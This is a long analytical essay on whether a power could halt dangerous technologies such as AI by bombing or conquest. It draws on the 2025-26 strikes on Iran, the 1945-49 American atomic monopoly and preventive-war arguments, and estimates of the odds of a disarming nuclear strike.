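Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that bombing Iran's nuclear programme would work less well than bombing Iraq's or Syria's had. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, probably had some secret ones, and could rebuild without much foreign help. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

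By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, meaning that 60 percent of its atoms were uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. An enrichment plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent, and only about four more to reach 90 percent. (Real plants also lose some of the uranium-235 along the way.) Somebody with enough 60 percent uranium therefore needs only a small plant to enrich it to 90 percent.

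Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but bombing started that morning and continued for 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's other enrichment plants. The campaign had largely overcome the problem of dispersal by hitting many places.

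According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the American part of the campaign had set back Iran's programme and seemed to have calmed the conflict, since a ceasefire soon followed. About eight months later, at the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel began another war against Iran. In early June, both sides kept breaking a fragile ceasefire, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes. In mid-November, The Jerusalem Post was still carrying headlines about an Iranian attack on an American radar in Bahrain and a threat of new strikes from President Trump.

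The bombing also largely ended the inspections. Just before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites bombed that June. The Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, what its composition was, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. Since February, the only nuclear site inspectors had visited was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and is of little use for making a bomb.

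In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the attackers had targeted, though a senior diplomat said nobody had established its location or condition. Rafael Grossi, who now leads the IAEA, had said in March that much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels.

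Bombing can therefore destroy facilities while leaving outsiders less certain about what remains. Before the bombing, Iran had working plants and the IAEA had an estimate of the stockpile precise to a tenth of a kilogram. Afterwards, the known plants were in ruins and the agency had no current estimate. Iran's government chose to keep the inspectors out, but a government that expects more bombing has reason not to want a published account of what survived and where.

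The strikes may still have helped the attackers. Grossi told the Associated Press that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. Losing the known plants must have made it harder to finish the enrichment. American and Israeli intelligence may also know much that the IAEA does not. But bombing has not given outsiders a way to confirm that the work has stopped, and a halt that depends on everyone else holding back requires such confirmation.

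Iran could agree to send the uranium abroad, but its officials have rejected proposals to do so, and Trump says that Washington does not need a deal (International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026). The remaining option would be to send soldiers to hold the tunnels while engineers searched them, which would be much less than conquest. The soldiers would have to fight off the Iranian army until the digging was done, and the operation would work only if the uranium was in those tunnels.

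### What attackers can see and destroy

Bombing in Iran worked better against enrichment plants than against uranium already enriched. AI has a similar division between data centres and chip factories, which are large and fixed, and trained models and the knowledge of how to build them, which are easy to move.

| Target | What outsiders can see | What a strike destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
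| Enrichment plant | Little, if it is underground | Centrifuges | Uranium already enriched, and the engineers |
| Frontier data centre | A huge building with heavy power lines and cooling | Chips and electrical equipment | Copies of the models kept elsewhere |
| Advanced chip factory | One of a few well-known sites | Future supply of chips | Chips already in use |
| Model weights and algorithms | Almost nothing | Copies in the building | All other copies, and published ideas |
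| Molecular laboratory | An ordinary research building | Microscopes and other instruments | Designs, skilled staff and similar laboratories |

AI research looks easier to stop from the air than Drexler expected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, argues that limits on AI training are practical to check because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. No country can yet make the best AI chips entirely by itself, whereas several fairly poor countries have built uranium centrifuges.

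Iran could put an enrichment plant inside a mountain because centrifuges take up little space and use modest amounts of power. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, so even a buried one would need power lines running in and a way to get the heat out, and an enemy could bomb those instead.

On this view, attackers could stop research without finding every laboratory, by hitting a few dozen known buildings and cutting off the supply of new chips. Researchers would still have ideas but no computers large enough to test them. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf make such strikes look feasible, but those buildings were close to Iran, and customers of a damaged data centre can often move their work to another one. A campaign against a large country would have to reach sites deep inside it and destroy enough of them that researchers could not move their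 work elsewhere.

Bombing chip factories would have a longer-lasting effect, because they take years to build. But it would hurt many countries besides the intended one. If China destroyed the factories in Taiwan, for example, it would cut off the chip supply of American companies and many of its own. That might suit somebody who wanted a worldwide halt, but a government trying to win the race would probably prefer export controls, which deny chips only to its rival. Neither measure would stop the chips already in use, which can keep working for years.

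### Hidden chips and copied models

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside monitored buildings. The chip limit is so low because a much larger cluster could reach the banned threshold quickly. Each chip can do about 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 16 would need about two years to reach the threshold, but a thousand would need only about 12 days. At the paper's prices, a thousand chips would cost about $31 million. They would use roughly 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory.

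A cluster like that could train a fairly strong model. The paper puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, or about 46 days on the thousand chips. A run of 10^27 operations, closer to the size of the largest projects, would take them about 32 years. A government could connect many hidden clusters over a network, but this would slow training and give spies more chances to find a site. Bombing could therefore make it very hard to train the largest models in secret, but smaller ones would still be possible.

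Better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so a country could regain its earlier AI capability without replacing the chips it lost to air strikes. Suppose that strikes left it with one hundredth of its AI computing, and that each year better methods cut the amount needed to a third of the previous year's level. After about four years, the country could train a model as capable as the ones it was training before the attack. Recovery might take longer, because researchers need computing to discover better methods, or less time, because the country would surely try to rebuild. Four years could be valuable to somebody seeking a temporary halt while others made AI safer. A permanent halt would require more strikes, against smaller and smaller targets.

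Bombing data centres would not destroy copies of finished models kept elsewhere. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 fit on a one-terabyte drive, and since the company published them, anyone may have a copy. A government that expected an attack could store its best secret models in several embassies. It would still need chips to run them, and far more to run thousands of copies at once, so losing its data centres would greatly reduce what it could do with them. But it would not have to train them again. Iraq's bomb programme declined partly because its scientists lost their expertise over the years, whereas a stored model would keep its abilities and could help later researchers continue the work.

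The draft treaty relies heavily on people inside the country. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to track chips through supply chains and power use, but they also call for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, interviews with researchers and, at first, continuous physical access to the chips. They think these measures would be enough today but might not be later, as methods improve and hardware spreads. They consider AI research unusually easy to monitor and still want inspectors on site, so a coalition with only aircraft and satellites would have difficulty telling when the work had stopped.

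Drexler's premise is most plausible for molecular manufacturing. The researchers in Ottawa who placed carbon atoms two at a time used a scanning microscope, and many universities have similar instruments for studying surfaces. A satellite could not tell these laboratories apart. Nobody has found a scarce component that this research depends on, as AI research depends on AI chips, and a desktop factory of the kind Drexler later described could make the parts for its own replacement. In another scenario from the Foresight Institute, the great powers run public and secret programmes at the same time. An air force might destroy every public laboratory but miss the secret ones, and there would be no inspectors to find them.

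## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Drexler's third premise is that some of the states a conqueror would have to occupy have nuclear weapons. This did not apply for about four years, between the first American atomic test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. During that time, the United States could have gone to war to stop other countries from getting the bomb without facing nuclear retaliation. Some well-known people thought it should at least threaten war.

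The fear behind this idea was common. Deudney writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that people who wanted a new world political order dominated the debate over nuclear weapons from 1945 to about 1960. Many of them expected a nuclear war unless such an order was created, and thought there was very little time to prevent it.

### The Baruch Plan

The American government first tried to stop the spread of the bomb by treaty. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because any country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to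 judge the purpose of the work in its laboratories.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added a demand for swift and certain punishment of violators, and insisted that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. Acheson thought this would add nothing to the treaty and would give the Russians a reason to refuse it. Punishing a great power meant going to war with it, and a veto would be unlikely to stop countries that were willing to do that.

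The Soviet Union had several reasons to reject the American plan. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so without a veto a majority could have given legal cover to an attack on Soviet territory. Foreign managers and inspectors would have entered a country that kept even routine economic statistics secret, and could have learned where to bomb it. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, and would still have known how to make more afterward. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

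Better drafting would probably not have saved the proposed treaty, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Washington might also have stopped wanting such a treaty. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, warned that atomic disarmament would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the stronger army. It added that if Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective controls on all weapons but changed nothing else, the United States would have to think carefully about whether to agree. It also said that real control of atomic energy would require the Soviet Union to open up so much that its political system would have to start changing. Drexler later made a similar point about inspecting laboratories for nanotechnology and AI.

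### Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, had gone to prison for his pacifist campaigning in the First World War but supported the Second. On 1 September 1945, less than a month after Hiroshima, he wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to found a world empire, which he "should not dream of advocating". Ray Perkins quotes the letter in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), a careful reconstruction of what Russell said and when.

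By October Russell was advocating a conditional version in the magazine *Cavalcade*. The United States and its friends should form a confederation with control over armaments, and invite the Soviet Union to join. Joining would mean giving up the right to make war, though not socialism. If the Soviet government still refused after time to think, war would be justified, provided that:

- peaceful persuasion had failed;
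- the confederation could win without exhausting itself;
- the world government would be democratic;
- the purpose was to make later wars less likely.

Russell thought a war between two atomic powers was bound to come and would be far worse than one fought while only one side had the bomb. He also thought Stalin resembled Hitler, whom concessions had only encouraged. But in December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that Russia would probably give in to an ultimatum, and that if it did not, the world might survive the resulting war and come out of it with a single government.

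In 1948, when communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Russell lost his confidence that the Soviet Union would yield to a threat of war. In March he still wanted to make the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he still wanted to press them. That November, at Westminster School in London, somebody asked him about Britain's chances in another war. He replied that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and said that the choice between the other two seemed clear.

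Newspapers reported that Russell wanted to attack at once, which he repeatedly denied. In his Nobel Prize lecture of 1950 he suggested that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1953 he called the story "a Communist invention". Then Marseille published the letter. When the BBC asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had forgotten his earlier view, but Perkins finds this hard to believe, since Russell had described it in print in 1951.

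Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell admitted to more than he had advocated. According to Blitz, Russell never advocated preventive war, only a threat that would have prevented war, since Moscow could have avoided attack by agreeing to international control. Perkins calls the policy a form of preventive war, but distinguishes an ultimatum that Russell expected to succeed from the one in the Marseille letter, which he expected to fail.

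The distinction is fair to Russell, but it would not have helped a government much. As he said in 1959, you cannot make a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. An American president who took his advice would have needed a plan for the war and some reason to think Stalin would back down.

There was evidence that threats might not make the Soviet Union yield. Blitz points out that Russell seems never to have addressed the argument of the American diplomat George Kennan, who said in 1947 that open threats could make it impossible for the Soviet government to yield without humiliation, even when yielding was sensible. Kennan wanted patient containment of Soviet expansion instead. Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's hopes for world government, wanted to set it up without the Soviet Union if necessary and let the Soviets join later. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade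 of West Berlin, the United States sent bombers of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima to bases in Britain. Stalin kept the blockade going until the following May. He does not seem to have been easily frightened, although this was not a real test of Russell's policy, because Truman never issued an ultimatum and the bombers had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

### Burnham and von Neumann

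James Burnham, an American political theorist and former Trotskyist, made a harsher argument in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He thought that two rival powers with atomic weapons would eventually fight, because each would always fear that the other would strike first, and that only a monopoly on the weapons could be safe. An international body could hold the monopoly in principle, but Burnham did not believe that nations could agree on a world government in time. He thought that only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to impose one, and he preferred an American empire to a communist one. He wanted to start with a political union of the United States, Britain and the British dominions. He accepted that his policy could lead to war, but he did not call for an immediate attack.

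Russell's confederation would have required the United States to give up some of its sovereignty, which he admitted was utopian. Burnham avoided this difficulty by leaving the bomb under American control, so everyone else's safety would have depended on how Americans chose to use it.

The most famous words in favour of preventive war come from John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on the bomb. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he supposedly remarked, adding that if somebody proposed five o'clock he would prefer one o'clock. Blitz traces the quotation to Blair (1957), *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in *Life* magazine, so von Neumann could not confirm or correct it. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* dates the *Life* article to 1950, probably through confusion with the year in which he is supposed to have made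 the remark. If he did make it in 1950, the monopoly had already ended, and he wanted to attack a country that had a few bombs of its own.

This made some sense, because the Soviet Union could not yet do much with its bombs. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument people were making that year. America's effective lead would never be greater, they argued, and once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred bombs it could destroy the centres of American industry, however many more the United States had. Military men thought similarly. In a history of American planning for preventive war, Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that leaders often expressed it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Officers who spoke plainly risked their careers. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson,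 after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

### How many bombs there were

The United States did not have enough atomic bombs for the short, winnable war Russell envisaged. In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces estimated that a war against the Soviet Union would take at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought these numbers excessive, but the country could not supply even a fraction of them.

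| Date | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| Mid-1946 | 9 | 0 |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | 0 |
| Mid-1948 | About 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | About 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | About 300 | About 5 |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg published the declassified American figures up to 1948, and the later ones come from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's count for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rosenberg found that none of the bombs up to 1948 was kept assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 aircraft could carry the bombs. When the Strategic Air Command rehearsed a night attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, no crew completed the mission as planned.

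Russell did not know the size of the arsenal, which was so secret that even Truman did not learn the exact number of bombs until April 1947. The Soviet government may have had a better idea. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on production figures for uranium and plutonium, from which Soviet scientists could estimate how many bombs the Americans could make.

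### The Harmon Report

By 1949 the United States had enough bombs for a serious war plan, called TROJAN, which opened with an attack on 70 Soviet cities over about 30 days. According to Rosenberg, the plan called for 133 atomic bombs, more than twice as many as the country had owned the summer before.

Perkins describes TROJAN as a plan for a surprise attack, but the planners assumed that Soviet aggression had forced the war on the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee what the bombing would achieve. Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force led the committee, which had two officers each from the Air Force, Army and Navy. It reported on 12 May 1949, less than four months before the first Soviet test (Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*).

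The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, and left the chances of that to another study. Even so, it predicted that Soviet industry would lose only 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, and not permanently. It also predicted that up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities would die, with another 4 million casualties. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite roughly ten times as many deaths.

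Harmon and colleagues concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people. Most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof that their government had been right about the West, and would fight harder. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would then run short of fuel, because the bombs would damage the oil refineries most.

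According to the intelligence estimate behind the report, the Soviet Union could overrun most of Western Europe in about 90 days. The analysts had been told nothing about the timing or scale of the planned atomic attacks, so they could not estimate how much the bombs would slow the advance.

The three services were fighting over money, so the Army and Navy officers had an interest in doubting what bombers could do. But the Air Force members signed too, and the committee considered early use of the bomb a great advantage in any war with the Soviet Union. It wanted the country ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the conclusions, though they thought the damage to oil and the speed of the attack would make recovery harder. They regarded the psychological predictions as informed opinion.

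Almost everything in the report would also apply to a war the Americans started. A surprise attack might have caught more Soviet aircraft on the ground, but it would not have made refineries a larger share of the economy or the Soviet people more willing to surrender. To stop the Soviet bomb programme for good, the Americans would have had to follow the bombing with an invasion and supply enough troops to occupy the country.

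### Why Washington decided against war

In NSC 68, the National Security Council finally considered preventive war, along with isolation, continuing existing policy, and a rapid military build-up, which it recommended. The Council took the Soviet threat seriously. Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb a few months earlier, and the Council expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs as early as 1954. It considered that number critical because about half the bombs might reach their targets, and 100 would seriously damage the United States.

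NSC 68 granted that the supporters of war had one "powerful argument in the light of history", that free countries might never mobilise properly except in a war. But it rejected their policy, arguing that a surprise atomic attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. Americans would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". Many people abroad would doubt that the war was just, especially in Western Europe if it had led to Soviet occupation there, so the victors would struggle to build a decent international order afterwards. The review did allow pre-emptive war against an attack that was under way or about to be launched.

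*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Defense Department's files, concludes that aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. That may be right, but it is hard to tell how much the moral objection counted, because there was also a military one. The Joint Chiefs had no promising plan of conquest, so nobody had to reject one on moral grounds.

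### Whether it was a missed chance

A supporter of preventive war can reply that the United States chose to have few bombs. After 1945 it sent its army home, let many of its bomb scientists return to universities, and built weapons slowly. When it tried harder, the stockpile grew from about 50 to about 300 in two years. A government determined from the start to keep its monopoly might have had a much larger arsenal by 1947 and a large army still in Europe, facing a Soviet Union exhausted by the German invasion.

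This is a reasonable point about what American factories could have done, but it is less convincing about politics. The president would have had to tell soldiers who had just beaten Germany and Japan that they were staying on to conquer an ally over a weapon it did not have. Until 1949 Stalin had no bomb to threaten New York, but his army could still have threatened Western Europe, with Paris within its reach. That gave the Americans some of the same reason to hold back that the prospect of nuclear retaliation gave them later.

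The Americans also did not know how much time they had. In September 1949, after the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one. After air samples confirmed the test, the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred for a while to believe that there had been a laboratory accident (Wolk 2000, *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*). A government that put off an attack until its arsenal was big enough, or until the danger was plain, could easily have waited too long.

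The strongest evidence that the Americans were right to wait seems to be that the feared war never came. In April 1948 Russell ranked the possible futures. He most wanted the two sides to divide the world and leave each other alone, but thought this unlikely. His second choice was an early war that America won. The next forty years or so roughly matched his first choice, and then the Soviet Union gave up communism, which he had considered highly improbable. A war fought in 1948 based on his forecasts would have killed millions of people to prevent a later war that did not happen.

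But a risk can be real even if the event never happens. If the chance of a large nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would be about 46 percent, so our survival would not be very surprising. At 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 10 percent. The peaceful record is strong evidence against Russell's near-certainty of war, but it cannot show that the danger was small, partly because only survivors can examine it.

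By Russell's reasoning, even a modest risk of a later war might have justified an early one. To use invented numbers, suppose an early war would kill 30 million people and a later one 300 million. If the early war removed all danger of the later one, it would save lives on average whenever the later war was more than 10 percent likely. But if the danger could return, the early war would have to lower the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. Bombing that left the Soviet government in power, angrier than before and with its scientists alive, might not have lowered that chance at all. To get the full benefit, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union and then stop anyone else from building a bomb.

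Nuclear weapons may also be a poor guide to other dangers. Governments have refrained from using them since 1945 partly because they feared they would suffer for it. That fear would not restrain a replicator that escapes from a laboratory, or an AI that its makers cannot control.

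## Disarming and occupying a country with nuclear weapons

American officers planning for war in early 1949 worried about the Soviet army, but they did not have to worry about Soviet atomic bombs. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and a power that wanted to impose a halt by conquest would have to invade each one that refused. It would have to destroy or disable that country's nuclear forces, then control the country well enough to search its laboratories. Drexler thought this unsafe but did not say how unsafe.

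### How countries protect their weapons

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy those weapons before anyone can fire them. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) explains that this is very hard because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, each one does so much damage that the attacker has to find nearly all of them, and defences let many missiles through.

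Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find. Britain relies on them entirely and keeps at least one at sea at all times with about 40 warheads aboard. Russia, China and others also put missiles on heavy trucks, which can leave their bases and hide in a crisis.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that protects a missile from anything but a very close explosion. Satellites can photograph silos, so a country that uses them depends on their strength, their number and its ability to launch quickly. Its warning satellites detect the heat of an enemy launch, its radars confirm the attack, and its leaders can then fire the silo missiles before the enemy's warheads land. The United States keeps this option, though War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* describes it as a way to deter an attack more than a way to save the missiles.

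Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the size of each nuclear-armed country's arsenal as of January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, written for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. They count a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces.

| Country | Usable warheads | Deployed | Main forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 submarines, silos, mobile launchers, bombers |
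| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 submarines, 400 silo missiles, bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 submarines, silos, mobile launchers, bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines, 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Aircraft, land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Aircraft, land-based missiles |
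| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |

Governments keep the exact number of their warheads secret. North Korea, for example, may have made enough material for at least 90 warheads, so an attacker who destroyed 60 could not be sure that none were left.

China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, so a surprise attack on the storage sites could destroy much of the arsenal if the attacker knew where every site was. But surprise would be hard to achieve, because a large invasion force takes months to assemble, and China could use those months to move its warheads onto submarines and trucks. If the attacker struck first and gathered its army afterwards, China's surviving forces would have the same months to prepare.

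China is also building a warning system. The US Defense Department says China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to reach China.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has N warheads, and each independently has the same chance, s, of surviving the attack and reaching a target. The chance that none reaches a target is then (1 − s)^N.

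China has roughly 600 warheads. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of them and shot down 90 percent of the rest, each warhead's chance of arriving would be 1 percent. That would be a remarkable military success, but six warheads would still arrive on average, and the chance of none arriving would be about 0.2 percent. To have a 90 percent chance that none arrived, the attacker would need to reduce each warhead's chance of arriving to below about 0.018 percent, or one in 5,700.

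An attacker is more likely to stop every warhead when the arsenal is smaller. If each warhead independently has a 1 percent chance of arriving, the chance that none arrives is about 15 percent for India's 190 warheads, 55 percent for North Korea's 60, and one in 70 million for Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads.

That last figure isn't literally accurate, because warheads share submarines, storage sites and commanders, so their chances of getting through are not independent. The British submarine at sea carries 40 warheads. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking it before it fires, there is a 90 percent chance that no warheads arrive. If each warhead instead had a separate 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that none arrived would be only 1.5 percent, although the average number arriving is four in both cases.

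The command system matters even more. An attacker that killed everyone who could order a launch, or cut all their communications, might leave hundreds of working missiles unused. If the chance of preventing any launch this way is c, the chance that nothing arrives becomes c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^N. With 600 warheads and s at 1 percent, this is very close to c, so an attacker with an even chance of disabling the command system would have about an even chance of escaping retaliation.

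This is probably a disarming strike's best chance of success, and governments have spent decades guarding against it. Each British prime minister writes a letter for submarine captains to open if an attack has wiped out the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Some of these arrangements might fail, but an attacker could hardly test them beforehand. Unless far better AI gave it a new way to find out, it would be risking its own cities on a guess about c.

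### Whether disarming strikes have become easier

Press and another American political scientist, Keir Lieber, have made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces.) In the Belfer Center's summary of the paper, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

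Most of the improvement came from better aim. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the typical miss raises the chance of destroying the silo as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Press puts the typical miss of the most advanced American missile at 183 metres in the mid-1980s, and at about 60 metres after recent upgrades. Attackers can also now aim three or more warheads at the same silo. They used to be limited to two because the explosions could destroy warheads arriving later.

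Suppose an attacker targets 200 silos, and each warhead has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying its target. One warhead per silo would leave 20 silos intact on average. Two per silo would leave two intact on average, with a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82 percent but require 600 warheads.

China has about 320 new silos, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that they hold only about 150 warheads. An attacker that didn't know which silos held nuclear missiles would have to hit all of them. Firing three warheads at each silo would take 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed. The attack would have about an 86 percent chance of destroying all 150 missiles, assuming each carries one warhead and is still in its silo when the American warheads land.

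Finding hidden weapons is harder than hitting silos. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think a similar search would go better now, with radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground and software that picks out faint patterns in the data. They also point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine that went to sea.

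Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept their figures for silos. In a 2018 exchange of letters with the pair, the physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that they had not shown any serious threat to submarines deep in the ocean. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT added that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their warheads in silos, and that methods of hiding weapons would improve along with methods of finding them. The point about silos is now out of date because China has built its new missile fields, but the point about submarines has held up better. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas likewise found no valid technical basis for thinking that American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

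Lieber and Press replied that submarines had been vulnerable before and might be again, and that Russian and Chinese submarines face a harder task than American ones because the United States leads in undersea warfare. Submarine vulnerability would therefore help an American conqueror more than a Chinese or Russian one.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that satellites with ordinary cameras can see an average place on land only about 30 percent of the time because of darkness and cloud. Using weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four would be visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

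Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar satellites used to cost far too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and could take detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. A Finnish company now makes small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. They cover much less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface continuously.

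This supports Lieber and Press, but an attacker also has to recognise what it sees. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like a common lorry, hundreds of thousands of which were on Soviet roads. A country can also jam radars, scatter cheap decoy transmitters, and keep its best tricks secret until a war starts. A submarine moving slowly 100 metres down makes no surface waves that a radar satellite could detect. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that no advanced country is likely to gain a lasting advantage over another.

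CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* treats recent Israeli and Ukrainian attacks on unprotected strategic forces as a sign that such forces are becoming more vulnerable. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and used them to destroy bombers parked in the open. A submarine would be much harder to attack this way.

Lieber and Press are probably right that nuclear forces are easier to attack than they were in 1985. But a conqueror needs to destroy almost all of a country's nuclear weapons, and Lieber and Press do not say that anyone could do this to a major power. They think the strongest countries should still be able to protect their arsenals, while weaker ones struggle to. A disarming strike looks most promising against North Korea, which is far behind the leading countries in AI.

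### What a failed strike would cost

Most of China's newer long-range warheads probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Six of them exploding over large cities would probably kill millions of people.

The attack itself would also kill people in the country being disarmed. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that very accurate weapons of less than a kiloton could cut the deaths from an attack on American missile silos to between 10,000 and 40,000. But attackers would need powerful warheads for bomber bases and deep command posts, so a full disarming attack would kill several million people.

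A larger nuclear war could also cause famine. Soot from burning cities can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests if enough of it rises above the rain clouds. In a 2022 modelling study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues found that more than five million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country. They estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

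The smallest war modeled involved 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima and produced five million tonnes of soot. Six 300-kiloton warheads would have slightly more total explosive power but would burn fewer places. If the model is right, even a disarming strike that nearly succeeded might damage harvests around the world.

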